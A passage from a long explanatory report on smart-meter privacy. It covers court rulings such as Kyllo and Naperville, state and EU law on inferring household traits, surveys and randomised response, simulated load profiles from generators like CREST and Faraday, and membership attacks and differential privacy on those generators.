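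British network operators can take half-hourly data without consent only if the regulator has approved their plan to prevent readings from being linked to individual homes, for example by adding up the readings from several homes. Other companies need the household's permission. The police can ask a supplier for a customer's data. Data protection law allows the supplier to hand over what is needed to investigate a crime, without warning the customer, but does not by itself require the supplier to do so.

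### When a meter reading is a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches by the government. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents pointed a thermal camera at a house in Oregon and saw that the garage roof and one wall were unusually warm. They concluded that Danny Kyllo was growing cannabis under lamps. The Supreme Court ruled that the agents had searched the home, because they had used a device that was not in general public use to learn details they could otherwise have learned only by going inside. The majority also rejected the argument that learning something by inference cannot be a search. This matters for smart meters because a reading contains only an amount of energy, so any conclusion about the occupants is an inference.

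The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning to smart meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), which EFF calls the first case on the question. Naperville, a city in Illinois, runs its own electricity utility and had received $11 million in federal money to modernise its grid. It recorded every home's electricity use every 15 minutes and kept the data for up to three years. Residents could not opt out. They could have a meter without a wireless connection, but it recorded the same data, which an employee collected by hand.

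The judges held that this collection was a search. They found the readings at least as revealing as the thermal imaging in Kyllo, and noted that police could use them to detect grow lamps in many homes over many years. The city argued that residents had given up their privacy by choosing to buy electricity from it. The judges rejected this argument because "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all".

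However, they held that the search was reasonable. The utility's employees collected the data, they were not looking for crimes, and the city had promised not to give customer data to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges weighed this limited intrusion against the benefits of faster repairs after power cuts, lower labour costs and time-based prices. They warned that their conclusion could change if a city took readings more often or made the data easier for the police to obtain. The Sacramento program came much closer to the second situation, in which the police can get the data more easily.

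The Naperville decision is weak evidence of what 15-minute readings can reveal. The city asked the court to dismiss the case before trial, so the judges had to accept the residents' plausible allegations as true, including that the readings showed when people slept and ate. Researchers have hardly tested that claim at this resolution.

The ruling may also be temporary. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, noted that the collection counts as a search only until the technology comes into general public use. The judges had described smart meters as a tool of "a portion of a highly specialized industry", but by the end of 2023 they made up more than three quarters of American electricity meters. Still, the judges compared them with aircraft, which ordinary people routinely fly in. People cannot use their own smart meters to look into a neighbour's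 home, so the spread of meters does not clearly change the result.

The Fourth Amendment also restricts only the government, so a privately owned utility can take the same readings without conducting a "search". If police later ask that utility for the records, they may rely on the third-party doctrine, under which people lose much of their protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. In 2011, another federal appeals court applied the doctrine to records from conventional meters. The Naperville judges doubted that it extends to smart meters, but they did not need to decide this because the city itself had collected the data.

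### A patchwork of state rules

State laws and regulators fill some of these gaps in different ways. Texas law gives customers ownership of their meter data. Besides its exception for police investigations, California lets utilities share consumption data without the customer's consent for grid operations and energy-efficiency programmes. Vermont lets customers refuse a smart meter without paying a fee, while SMUD's customers in California had to pay for an analogue one.

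Colorado's regulator adopted a "15/15" rule for combined data that utilities release without customers' consent. The group must contain at least 15 customers, and none may account for more than 15% of the total. In a street of 20 homes that together use 10,000 kWh a month, the utility could release the total if no home used more than 1,500 kWh. If one home used 2,000 kWh to run a pool and charge two cars, the utility would have to enlarge the group or leave that home out. The rule makes it harder to learn about a household with unusually high use from a neighbourhood's total, but it does not apply to a company that receives individual households' load profiles with the customers' permission.

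California's general privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, is unusual in also naming inferences. It counts them as personal information when a business draws them from other personal information to profile a consumer. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that consumers who ask for their data are normally entitled to see these inferences too. The law covers larger businesses but not public bodies such as SMUD, so a SMUD customer could not use it to ask whether an analyst had marked their home as a possible cannabis farm.

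### Equality law

Equality law applies at a later stage, when a company treats someone worse. The characteristics it covers are different from the GDPR's special categories:

| Attribute | GDPR special category | EU-wide ban on discrimination in goods and services | Ban in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | no | yes | yes |
| Ethnic origin | yes | yes | yes |
| Religion | yes | no | yes |
| Health | yes | no | if it amounts to a disability |
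| Age | no | no | yes, with exceptions |
| Income or wealth | no | no | no |

EU law gives gender no special protection when a company infers it, but considerable protection when the company uses it to set a price. It gives wealth no such protection in either case, so a supplier that charged poorer households more would break equality law only if this also indirectly discriminated against a protected group, or if a national law covered economic status. Individual EU countries often go further than EU law requires.

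The Test-Achats ruling (case C-236/09) shows how strict the ban on sex discrimination can be. An EU directive had let countries allow insurers to charge women and men different premiums if reliable statistics showed a difference in risk. After a Belgian consumers' association challenged this exception, the Court of Justice struck it down in 2011, with effect from December 2012. Insurers could no longer justify charging men more by proving that men as a group cost more to insure. An insurer that inferred a customer's sex from a load profile and set the premium accordingly would have an even weaker defence, because the inference would often be wrong.

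Proxies are harder to deal with. The European Commission's guidelines on the ruling let insurers use a factor correlated with sex if it is a risk factor in its own right. For example, engine size can affect a car insurance premium, even though more men drive powerful cars. By analogy, a home insurer could probably charge more for houses that are often empty, but not for evening cooking if the only reason was that more women cook.

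A case about electricity meters suggests that equality law may also protect people a company has misclassified. In a mostly Roma district, the Bulgarian company CHEZ had put its meters six or seven metres above the ground, supposedly to prevent tampering. Elsewhere its meters were at a normal height. A non-Roma shopkeeper in the district complained that she could not read her meter. The Court of Justice ruled in 2015 that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because the measure affected her together with her Roma neighbours. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company's reasons justified the measure. In Great Britain, treating someone worse because of a characteristic they are wrongly believed to have can also be direct discrimination. A man whom a program labels "woman" could then challenge a worse offer based on that label, if he found out about it.

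### Little law on the inference itself

Most of these legal rules apply when a company collects readings, passes them on or makes a decision. Fewer apply when a program infers something about a person from the readings. For example, the simple rule that predicted retirement from the ratio of evening to midday use contains nobody's personal data, so a company can develop it with volunteers and then own or sell it freely. The GDPR applies again when a supplier uses the rule on a customer's load profile. The supplier must have a legal ground, and the customer can ask to see the resulting label or object to it. If the supplier uses the label for direct marketing, it must stop when the customer objects.

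Correcting the label may be harder. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, but a program's output may be "70% likely to be retired". If a 40-year-old translator given this label complains, the supplier can answer that the estimate was correctly calculated and that three in ten such customers are not retired. On a better reading of the law, the supplier must stop treating the translator as retired once it knows the truth. But this helps only people who know about the label and are willing to tell the supplier more about themselves.

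The law protects people most strongly against important decisions that a computer makes alone, such as refusing credit. Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids these decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and it usually gives the person a right to human review. In a 2023 ruling about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Article 22 could therefore apply to an analytics company that sold lenders an "unemployment score" based on load profiles, even if the company never refused a loan. The UK relaxed its version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more automated decisions if people can contest them and ask for human review, but keeps tighter limits for special-category data.

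These rules probably would not cover a prediction used only to choose who gets a leaflet about cheap insulation, because the effect on each person is too small. The GDPR also has no general rule requiring a supplier to show that its classifier does better than always choosing the most common answer. The EU's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for programs that assess people's creditworthiness, but its list of high-risk uses does not include ordinary customer segmentation by an electricity supplier.

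Lawmakers could forbid suppliers to infer certain attributes, but such a ban would be hard to write and enforce. A forecast for one home implicitly estimates when people are in, and a supplier looking for customers in fuel poverty has to estimate their means. A narrower rule could apply when a supplier stores an inferred attribute under a customer's name or uses it to choose an offer. The supplier would have to tell the customer what it had inferred, why, and how often such inferences are wrong.

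## Is it better to ask people with a questionnaire?

A supplier that wants to know whether a customer has retired can ask. If the customer replies, the answer is usually more accurate than a guess based on the load profile, and the customer knows what they have disclosed. But most people don't reply to surveys, and those who do are often better off than those who don't. The supplier can also use the answers to train a program that makes predictions about everyone who didn't reply.

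### Facts about each person in the home

A questionnaire can ask about each occupant, while a meter records only their combined electricity use. The Smart Energy Research Lab (SERL), a British university project, collects readings from more than 13,000 homes that have agreed to take part. Its questionnaire asks how many males and females of each age group live in the home and what the working situation is of everyone aged 16 or over (Webborn, Few and colleagues, 2021, *The SERL Observatory Dataset*).

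People can also skip a question or correct an answer. A customer who retires can tell the supplier right away, whereas the program that Hopf and colleagues built needed about 15 weeks of readings to get most of the benefit of averaging.

Respondents make mistakes. SERL flagged 5.3% of responses to the question about work as errors, and 1.7% of those to the question about age and sex. Some people had apparently written the hours worked instead of the number of workers. SERL could flag only answers that contradicted others, such as more workers than occupants, so the real error rate is probably higher. Even so, the neural network that inferred employment was wrong about roughly 28% of people living alone.

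### Missing and false answers

Recruiting people is slow and expensive. *Increasing response rates and improving research design*, by Webborn, McKenna and colleagues, describes an experiment in which SERL sent up to four letters to each of 18,000 addresses and recruited 1,711 participants, or 9.5%. Offering participants a £5 voucher raised the response rate by about one percentage point. If the rate rises from 9% to 10%, 1,000 invitations bring in 100 participants instead of 90, but all 100 receive a voucher, so each extra participant costs £50 in vouchers alone.

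People who agree to a survey may still leave out the most sensitive answers. In the Irish trial, annual income was available for only 45.6% of customers, according to *Socio-Demographic Characteristics Prediction using Soft Clustering of Load Consumption Data* by Cheung, Kuppannagari and Prasanna. Some of the others gave a rough weekly figure instead.

The people who respond also differ from the rest of the population. In England, the share of owner-occupiers among SERL's respondents was 15.7 percentage points higher than in a national housing survey. Respondents were also more likely than people in another national survey to say they were living comfortably. SERL had tried to prevent this by recruiting more heavily in deprived areas, which ended up slightly overrepresented. But within any area, better-off people may be more willing to reply. Smart meters are also less common in flats and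 rented homes, which explains part of the gap.

False answers are harder to detect. In *Unraveling honest responding*, Zaal, Ongena and colleagues (2026) describe how people give inaccurate answers to make a better impression, sometimes without realising it. Someone who is behind on the electricity bill may well tell the supplier that they have no money problems.

Inference seems to avoid these difficulties because every home with a smart meter has a load profile. Cheung and colleagues proposed using the readings to predict the missing answers, so that utilities could offer customers suitable incentives to shift their electricity use. But for each attribute, they tested their program only on households that had answered the question. Their results don't show how well it works for people who refused, who may differ from those who answered. Under the proposal, utilities would also hold income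 estimates for customers who had declined to state their income.

### When a few answers expose everyone else

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this problem the "tyranny of the minority". A few people disclose a fact about themselves, and a company uses their data to infer the same fact about others who resemble them. Their example is the American retailer Target. Its analysts identified shopping habits typical of pregnant women from customers who had used its baby shower registry, then looked for the same habits in other customers' records.

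Surveyed homes have the same role in smart-meter research. The Swiss classifiers needed answers from only about 200 homes, roughly 2% of the utility's customers. Radovanovic and colleagues designed their experiments around a similar threat, in which someone obtains meter readings paired with survey answers, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to homes that disclosed nothing. A household that withholds its answers gains almost no protection, because the classifier would learn much the same rule from the other 199 homes. Its main protection is the classifier's inaccuracy, which is considerable for attributes such as income or the presence of children.

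This also weakens people's reasons to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes economic models in which each disclosure makes other people's privacy less valuable, since a company can already predict much of what they would reveal. In these models, people share more than is good for them as a group, even if they fully understand what they are giving up and getting in return.

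A participant's consent can justify using their own readings and answers for the purpose they agreed to, including training a classifier if they knew about it. To apply that classifier to a neighbour who agreed to nothing, the supplier needs a separate justification, such as the neighbour's own consent or a benefit that clearly outweighs the intrusion.

*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) proposes a test for such cases. A person's "predictive privacy" is violated if someone uses other people's data to predict sensitive information about that person, without their knowledge or against their will, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction does not have to be correct. A supplier that secretly labelled the 40-year-old translator "retired" and withheld a cheaper tariff would violate the translator's predictive privacy. Mühlhoff leaves open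 whether a prediction that nobody acts on is also a violation.

In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), 11 of 13 panellists agreed that a dataset's disclosure risk concerns only the people in it, and that objections to accurate predictions about others need a broader ethical framework. The distinction makes sense because social science consists largely of learning about many people from a few, and a rule against all such learning would also prevent research into who suffers from cold homes.

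A narrower rule would control how companies use the predictions. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) models a market in which people may disclose data freely, but a seller needs each customer's consent before using the resulting prediction to set that customer's price. Suppose the prediction would save one customer €30 and another €10, but cost a third €60. If the seller may use it for everyone, the customers lose €20 in total. Under a ban, they neither gain nor lose. If the seller has to ask, the first two agree, the third refuses, and the total gain is €40.

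The result depends on customers knowing how the prediction would affect them, which few people could work out for a load profile. In the model, refusing also reveals nothing new about a customer. In practice it might, because *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) points out that refusal can make a person conspicuous when almost everyone else consents. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes assemblies that would decide about data use collectively. Collective decisions suit a harm that affects a whole group, but they would also bind members who disagreed.

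### How the Smart Energy Research Lab handles consent

Barocas and Nissenbaum recommend learning from medical research, where patients see a consent form only after independent reviewers have judged that the study is worth its risks. SERL, which University College London leads, works similarly.

SERL chose addresses at random within each region and level of deprivation. It then used the national metering network to check which had a suitable smart meter, before the occupants had agreed to anything. SERL's *Public Notice* explains this step and says the project collects no consumption data without informed consent. People who received a letter could sign up online, or by post if they had not responded to earlier letters.

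Participants agree to let SERL collect half-hourly readings, including up to a year of past readings, and link them to other data about the home and area. The consent form asks when they moved in, so that SERL does not collect a previous household's data. SERL (2023) tells participants that they can withdraw at any time and that it will remind them once a year that it is still collecting their data. It also says that it will not sell the data or tell their energy company that they are taking part. If they withdraw or move, SERL stops collecting readings but keeps those already in the dataset.

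The rules for access to the British metering network require SERL to get consent, but its legal ground for using the data is a task in the public interest.

Only accredited researchers in the UK can use the data, and an independent board must approve each project. They work in a secure online environment with pseudonymous data, and staff check the results before release to make sure they don't expose any participant.

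These rules protect participants better than they protect other people. A finding that retired households use more electricity at midday identifies no participant, so it could pass the final check. A supplier could then apply it to its own customers. The board is better placed to consider this risk because it reviews a project's purpose before the work begins.

### Hiding an answer with a coin

In 1965, Warner proposed randomised response, a way to ask sensitive questions without learning any individual's true answer. In a common version, each person flips a coin in private and answers truthfully if it lands on heads. If it lands on tails, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

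Suppose that a supplier asks 1,000 customers whether they left the heating off last winter because they could not afford it, and 400 say yes. About 500 people answered at random, and about 250 of them said yes. The other 150 yes answers came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so the true share is about 30%:

true share = (share who say yes − 0.25) / 0.5 = (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.30

A single answer can't be trusted, but it does reveal something about the customer. A customer who left the heating off has a 75% chance of saying yes, compared with 25% for one who kept it on. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) calculates the same threefold ratio for this scheme. In this example, a customer who says yes has a 56% chance of having left the heating off, and one who says no has a 13% chance.

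The price is a larger sample. *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices* (2018) gives the variance of the estimate, which measures its random error. With n people, the two methods compare as follows:

direct question: 0.3 × 0.7 / n = 0.21 / n

with the coin: (0.4 × 0.6 / n) / 0.5² = 0.96 / n

The supplier would have to ask about 4.6 times as many customers to get an equally precise result. With 1,000 customers, the margin of error is six percentage points instead of three.

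It is also doubtful whether the method makes people more honest. For *More is not always better*, Höglinger and Jann recruited 6,505 people online to play dice games in which they could cheat to win $2, then asked them whether they had cheated. In one of the games, the researchers could see who had. Two versions of randomised response produced no fewer false answers than a direct question. A third version led more cheaters to admit it, but also made more honest players appear to have cheated. Zaal and colleagues warn that people may misunderstand or ignore the instructions. Many experiments on such techniques only check whether more people admit to something, so researchers can mistake confusion for honesty.

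Randomised response does not protect people outside the survey either. Suppose a researcher uses the coin to ask about retirement, and 50% of households with high midday electricity use say yes, compared with 30% of the others. By the formula, 50% of the first group and 10% of the second are retired. The researcher has no reliable answer from any single household, but can still predict retirement from midday use in homes that never took part.

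### Asking only for what the service needs

A supplier that offers a discount for flexible electricity use could ask whether the household can usually run the washing machine after nine in the evening. It does not need to know the customer's gender or income. In the earlier example, the supplier's model overlooked 180 carers who could have shifted their use, and this question would have given them a chance to say so. A carer who buys a timer could change the answer the same day, without waiting for the supplier to retrain a model.

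Some customers will exaggerate if answering "yes" earns them a discount. The supplier can avoid this by paying for the reductions that the meter records. In the CrowdFlex trial run by the British system operator NESO, customers completed 42,611 surveys and researchers also analysed their energy consumption.

The question has to be narrow to protect privacy. "Is anyone home at midday?" would also help the supplier find flexible households, but the answer could interest a burglar and reveals nearly as much as the answer to a question about retirement.

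Asking works less well for finding people who cannot afford to heat their homes. They may be ashamed to say so, and SERL's participants were less likely than people in a national survey to answer a question about how they were managing financially. A supplier could write to every customer offering insulation advice to those who need it. If few reply, it would be reasonable to use a prediction to decide who gets a second letter, provided that customers know about it and that nobody loses help because the prediction missed them.

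To audit its discounts for unfairness to carers, a supplier does have to ask a sample of customers whether they are carers. But it needs only group averages, so it could let them use the coin to randomise their answers.

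## Can simulated data replace real households' data?

Simulated load profiles can already replace real ones for some work, such as planning a local network or developing forecasting software. They are less reliable for studying unusual households, because the generators tend to reproduce average behaviour better than variety. Simulated profiles also protect only the people whose data went into the generator, since a company could still train a classifier on simulated homes and apply it to its real customers.

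There are two main ways to simulate household electricity data. A bottom-up simulator models residents, their activities and their appliances, then adds up the electricity the appliances use. A generative model learns from many real load profiles and produces new ones that resemble them.

### Building a day from diaries and appliances

CREST, a widely used British simulator, takes its name from the Centre for Renewable Energy Systems Technology at Loughborough University. Richardson, Thomson and colleagues, in *Domestic electricity use*, explain how it produces a reading for every minute of the day:

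1. The program gives a home one to five residents and up to 33 appliances, picking both at random in line with national statistics.
2. It simulates how many residents are at home and awake at each moment, based on thousands of one-day diaries from a national survey in 2000.
3. It looks up how likely it is that somebody is cooking, doing laundry or watching television at that time.
4. It converts this into the probability that each related appliance switches on, and draws a random number to decide whether it does.
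5. It adds up the power of everything that is running.

At 5.30 p.m. on a weekday, one person who is at home and awake has a 26% chance of cooking. With two people, the chance that at least one is cooking is 37%. It would be 45% if they cooked independently, so the diaries reflect shared meals.

If an oven has a 2% chance of switching on in each minute that somebody is cooking, then with one person up, the probability is 0.26 × 0.02 = 0.0052 per minute. The program turns the oven on if a random number between 0 and 1 is smaller than that. The researchers set the second factor, here 0.02, so that each appliance's average annual consumption is correct. For example, a chest freezer that uses 271 kWh a year in 14-minute runs at 190 watts has to start 6,116 times a year.

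Weather had a small role in the original version, where daylight affected lighting and monthly temperatures affected electric heating. McKenna and Thomson (2016) added a fuller model of heating in *High-resolution stochastic integrated thermal-electrical domestic demand model*.

CREST has an advantage for privacy, since it needs no household's load profile and therefore cannot leak one.

### Learning from real load profiles

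Faraday is a generative model from Centre for Net Zero, a research unit founded by the British supplier Octopus Energy. Its developers wanted to give researchers an alternative to collections such as SERL's, which have strict approval procedures. According to *Faraday* (2024), they trained the first version on more than 300 million half-hourly readings from 20,000 homes, along with labels such as property type and whether the household had an electric car.

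The first of the model's two parts is a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. One network compresses a day's 48 readings into a short code, and the other rebuilds the readings from that code. Training reduces the difference between the rebuilt and real readings. It also penalises errors at low, middle and high levels of consumption, because a network that only minimises the average error tends to smooth away the peaks that grid planners care about.

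The second part is a statistical model of how the codes and their labels are distributed. To simulate a flat with an electric car, Faraday draws random codes from this distribution and discards those whose labels don't match. The second network then turns each remaining code into a new day of readings.

Centre for Net Zero also started OpenSynth, an open community for sharing simulated energy data. OpenSynth now describes itself as covering real data as well. The first dataset contained 10 million simulated daily profiles. In *Centre for Net Zero and TU Delft Contribute New Datasets* (2025), LF Energy announced another 10 million, from a model trained on over 1.8 billion readings, about as many as 95,000 homes would produce over the 13 months covered. The developers resampled the supplier's customers to represent the UK, since one company's customers may differ from other households.

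In November 2025, Centre for Net Zero (2025) released a version that takes location into account. According to the dataset description, *cnz faraday 5.0*, the version sorts small areas of the UK into 30 clusters with similar consumption, so a user can request profiles typical of a particular area.

### Asking language models to invent a household

WattCouncil needs no load profiles for training. One language model generates a household with its working hours, then the weather, then the electricity used in each hour. A second model checks whether the routine fits the country's social norms, and a third checks whether the numbers are physically plausible. A controller, also a language model, accepts the result, sends it back for correction or restarts the process. In one example, producing eight daily profiles for one family took 52 model calls and more than nine minutes.

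*WattCouncil* compares 1,000 simulated profiles with data from 627 homes in the Irish trial, divided into five types of household. The correlation between the average simulated day and the average real day ranged from 0.57 to 0.84, depending on the season and type of household. The language models therefore reproduced the timing of electricity use reasonably well.

The simulated profiles were much less accurate for the amount of electricity used. The average error ranged from 62% to 94%, and was largest for families of four in detached houses. With an error of 94%, an hour in which real families used 1 kWh would be simulated as either 0.06 or 1.94 kWh. The developers suggest adding physical details such as insulation and appliance power ratings. For now, the profiles may help compare daily routines, but they are unsuitable for calculating bills or choosing cable sizes.

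### Are the simulated homes realistic?

Simulated data can match the average home but represent individual homes poorly. Researchers therefore also compare real and simulated data on the size and timing of peaks, how strongly each reading depends on earlier ones, and how many homes fall into each group of similar profiles.

CREST shows why the average is not enough. Richardson and colleagues compared CREST with a year of readings from 22 homes. *The diversity of residential electricity demand* (Ramírez-Mendiola, Grünewald and Eyre, 2017) later used data from 243 homes. The spread in this table is the standard deviation, which measures how much homes differ from one another.

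| Annual electricity use | Metered | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| 22 homes, average | 4,172 kWh | 4,124 kWh |
| 22 homes, spread | 1,943 kWh | 1,372 kWh |
| 243 homes, average | 3,945 kWh | 3,943 kWh |
| 243 homes, spread | 2,348 kWh | 1,405 kWh |

The averages match because the researchers calibrated the program to a chosen average. The simulated spread is too small in both comparisons, but only the larger sample was big enough to rule out chance. Most of the 243 homes had about a month of readings, from which Ramírez-Mendiola and colleagues estimated a year's use. Estimating this way could have exaggerated the real spread, but they found a similar gap in the 24 homes with a full year of data.

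The simulation leaves out almost all of the heaviest users. The curve that Ramírez-Mendiola and colleagues fitted to the 243 metered homes puts about 14 of them above 7,850 kWh a year. A bell curve with the simulation's average and spread would put fewer than one above that level. One likely reason is that CREST assigns appliances independently, whereas a home with a gas oven is also likely to have a gas hob. The missing heavy users matter less to a network planner, who needs the combined peak of many homes. On the 22 homes, CREST came within 7% of the measured combined peak.

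Faraday has done well in similar tests. Its combined profiles for the homes served by substations in Birmingham had peaks of about the right size and timing, although the constant background load was too high. Its developers also trained one forecasting program on real data from 2021 and another on simulated data for the same year. The two programs predicted real consumption in 2022 about equally well.

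Newer generators may be better still. *SmartMeterFM* (2026) tested statistically for any difference between the distributions of real and simulated profiles. In four classes of network customers, the new generator's profiles showed no significant difference from real ones, even in its worst month. Profiles from two older kinds of generator clearly differed from real ones. One of these was a variational autoencoder, the kind of network Faraday uses. However, some of these customers may be businesses, and failing to detect a difference does not prove there is none.

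A score on simulated data can also be misleadingly high. In *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data*, Catarino, Melo and colleagues (2025) used data from 1,117 London homes to predict which households were suited to a tariff with changing prices. The F1 score, averaged over both categories, was 67.5% with real data and 88.2% with the best simulated data. Their procedure splits each dataset into training and test parts, so the program trained on simulated homes was apparently also tested on simulated homes. The higher score may only mean that simulated homes are easier to classify than real ones.

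### Can a real household leak out?

A generative model can memorise parts of its training data, so researchers attack it to check for this. In *Defining ‘Good’*, Chai, Chadney and colleagues (2024) attacked a version of Faraday that they had trained on public data from London.

They first checked whether the generator had memorised its training data. If it had, the simulated profiles should be closer to the training homes than to similar homes not used in training, but they were not. They then ran a membership attack, in which a program predicts whether a particular profile was in the training data. It was right about half the time, no better than chance.

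Chai and colleagues do not consider these results reassuring. The homes inside and outside the training data were so alike that the attack had little chance of telling them apart, and the test for copies is least sensitive to unusual homes, which a model is most likely to memorise. They therefore planted 100 impossible days in the training data, each with an average of 6 kWh per half hour, about 20 times normal use. They counted a planted day as reconstructed if

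distance to the nearest simulated day ≤ 0.3 × size of the planted day

The distance between two days is the square root of the sum of the 48 squared half-hourly differences, and a day's size is its distance from a day with no consumption. A planted day with 6 kWh in every half hour has a size of √(48 × 6²) = 41.6, so the limit is 12.5. A simulated day with 4.5 kWh in every half hour is 10.4 away from it and counts as a reconstruction. At 4 kWh the distance is 13.9, which is over the limit.

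By this measure, a common technique to stop models from memorising data protected almost none of the planted days. But the result depends heavily on the limit. In one example, 18% of the planted days counted as reconstructed with a factor of 0.2, and 95% with 0.26. The planted days also resembled one another. A simulated day with a constant 6 kWh would be within the limit for almost all of them, so the test cannot distinguish copying one home from learning that a group of very heavy users exists. The result is still a useful warning for a household whose consumption is unlike anyone else's.

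Catarino and colleagues found some leakage with their membership attack. Its AUC (0.5 is chance) was between 0.61 and 0.64 for simulated data and 0.65 for the original data, so simulation removed little of the measured risk, which was already modest. But they do not specify whether the attack was trying to recognise real homes or simulated ones. If it was trying to recognise simulated homes, the scores are weak evidence about the risk to real households.

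### The price of a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy can limit leakage by adding noise during training, so that no single record has much influence on the model. A number called epsilon (ε) sets the limit on that influence, and a smaller value gives more protection. When Chai and colleagues trained Faraday with ε = 1, none of the planted days counted as reconstructed. With ε = 8, about a quarter did, hardly better than without differential privacy.

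The stronger protection (ε = 1) made the simulated profiles much less realistic, and forecasting programs trained on them made larger errors. Training also took about ten times as long. A program trained on these profiles to tell winter and spring from summer and autumn was more accurate than one trained on real data, but Chai and colleagues consider this a defect. The simulated data probably lacked the irregular days that make the task difficult.

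More training data reduced the damage. With 200,000 daily profiles, the researchers considered the results usable at ε = 4. But they report the share of reconstructed days only for ε = 1 and ε = 8, so it remains unclear whether any setting gives both good protection and good data.

The privacy guarantee may also protect households less than they would expect. The model trained on individual days of data, so the noise limits the influence of each day. If 200,000 days came from at most 5,567 homes, the average home contributed at least 36 days, and its habits could influence the model through all of them.

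*Differentially Private K-means Clustering Applied to Meter Data Analysis and Synthesis* (2021) proposes a simpler method that doesn't require training a large neural network. It groups similar load profiles under differential privacy, then draws new profiles from a standard statistical distribution for each group. How realistic the new profiles are depends on how well that distribution fits data from real homes.

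Evidence from other fields also suggests caution. In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim (2025) attacked simulated health and finance data without access to the generator or the real records. The attack looked for dense clusters of simulated records, which tend to form around real ones. It revealed some information about which real records had been used to train the generator, even when the generator used differential privacy, which limits such leakage but does not eliminate it.

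### Protecting one household and profiling another

Even a generator that leaked nothing about its training homes could help a company profile other people. If it accurately simulated retired and working households, an analyst could generate 1,000 simulated households of each type, train a classifier on them and label real customers without surveying anyone. This would work better with more realistic simulated data.

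In one experiment, Catarino and colleagues trained programs on simulated homes to predict real homes' hidden average consumption from other features of their electricity use. When the simulated homes came from one generator, the predictions explained 98% of the variation in average consumption between real homes. With another generator, they explained none of it, and the researchers recommend that generator for public release. It protected people because its data had lost the connection between average consumption and the other features, but such connections also make data useful for research.

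Average consumption is much easier to predict from other electricity features than income or gender would be. Chai and colleagues could not test income or gender because their data included no survey answers about them, and they call for research by people who have such data. A publisher can reduce the risk by leaving sensitive labels out. Faraday's labels cover the property, its technology, the tariff and the broad type of area, but not income or gender. A car charger or the type of area may still be weak evidence of income.

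### Stereotypes and missing homes

A language model asked for the load profile of a "low-income single mother" has to make assumptions about whether she works, when she cooks and whether she can afford to heat the home. If those assumptions follow a stereotype, every simulated mother may be out from nine to five, or at home all day. None of the tests described here covered such a request. WattCouncil's five household types specify the number of residents, the type of house and whether there are children, but they do not include income or distinguish single parents from couples.

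WattCouncil's checks can remove unusual homes from the simulated data. In a published example, the model that checks social norms flagged a father's working day as too long for Ireland. The controller rejected the profile, mainly because the heating was on in summer, and gave instructions to change his hours to roughly nine to five. Both corrections make the home more typical, but some fathers work long hours, and some people need heating in summer because they are ill. Alfonso Nguyen, who has to heat or cool his home almost constantly, might not pass such a check. The developers also chose their household types from the 20 most common groups in the Irish data, which left out everyone who lived in an apartment.

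Simulated households that vary less than real ones can change a decision even if their average is right. Suppose that 60 of 100 single mothers use 3 kWh a day at peak times and the other 40 use 0.5 kWh. The average is 2 kWh, and a generator gives all 100 simulated mothers exactly that amount. A new tariff adds 20 pence per kWh at peak times, and the supplier promises help to anyone who would pay more than 50 pence extra a day. Every simulated mother pays 40 pence extra, so the simulation shows nobody needing help, although 60 of the real mothers would pay 60 pence extra and qualify for it.

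Models based on data can have the same problem. CREST cannot simulate a home with more than five residents, and its original version distinguishes households only by how many people live there. In *Exploring socioeconomic and temporal characteristics of British and German residential energy demand* (2018), McKenna, Kleinebrahm and colleagues used time diaries to compare groups such as pensioners and families with children. Time diaries are a better foundation than a language model's assumptions, but the researchers had not yet checked the groups' simulated profiles against smart-meter data.

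Privacy measures can make unusual homes even rarer in simulated data. Faraday's online service refuses a request if too few training homes match it, and differential privacy weakens the influence of the days that differ most from the rest. Both measures are reasonable, because unusual households are the easiest to recognise. But a researcher who wants to know how a tariff affects people with home medical equipment may then find none in the simulated data. They would need readings from real households that had agreed to take part, accessed in a secure environment like SERL's.

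## Do coarser, noisier or pseudonymous readings protect households?

Coarser readings protect households only if they are much coarser than hourly, and even a weekly total still gives weak clues about who lives in a home. Replacing names with codes protects little, because a few readings are usually enough to single out a home. Adding noise to a citywide total can protect people well, but the same amount of noise makes a single home's record useless.

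How much a measure helps also depends on who is looking at the data:

| Measure | Who learns less | Who learns as much as before |
|---|---|---|
| Meter sends fewer readings | the supplier and everyone it shares data with | anyone with a device on the home's local network |
| Codes instead of names | researchers and companies that receive copies | the supplier |
| Encryption | eavesdroppers | the supplier and other authorised recipients |
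| Totals for many homes | readers of the totals | whoever adds up the readings, unless the meters disguise them first |
| Noise in published results | readers of the results | whoever holds the original readings |
| Battery or water heater that disguises use | everyone who uses the meter data | whoever controls the device |

### From 15 minutes to a week

Radovanovic and colleagues measured how coarser readings affect predictions about households. Of the 1,589 Austrian homes in their data, 1,208 had usable records. They split a year of 15-minute readings from each of these homes into 52 weeks, which gave 62,816 weekly records. They then made ten coarser versions by summing the readings over longer intervals, from 30 minutes to seven days.

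They then trained classifiers to predict eight attributes from a single week of readings: more than two residents, a living area above 100 square metres, ownership of the home, two types of dwelling, a heat pump, a sauna and a swimming pool. They looked for pools only from May to September and saunas only from November to March.

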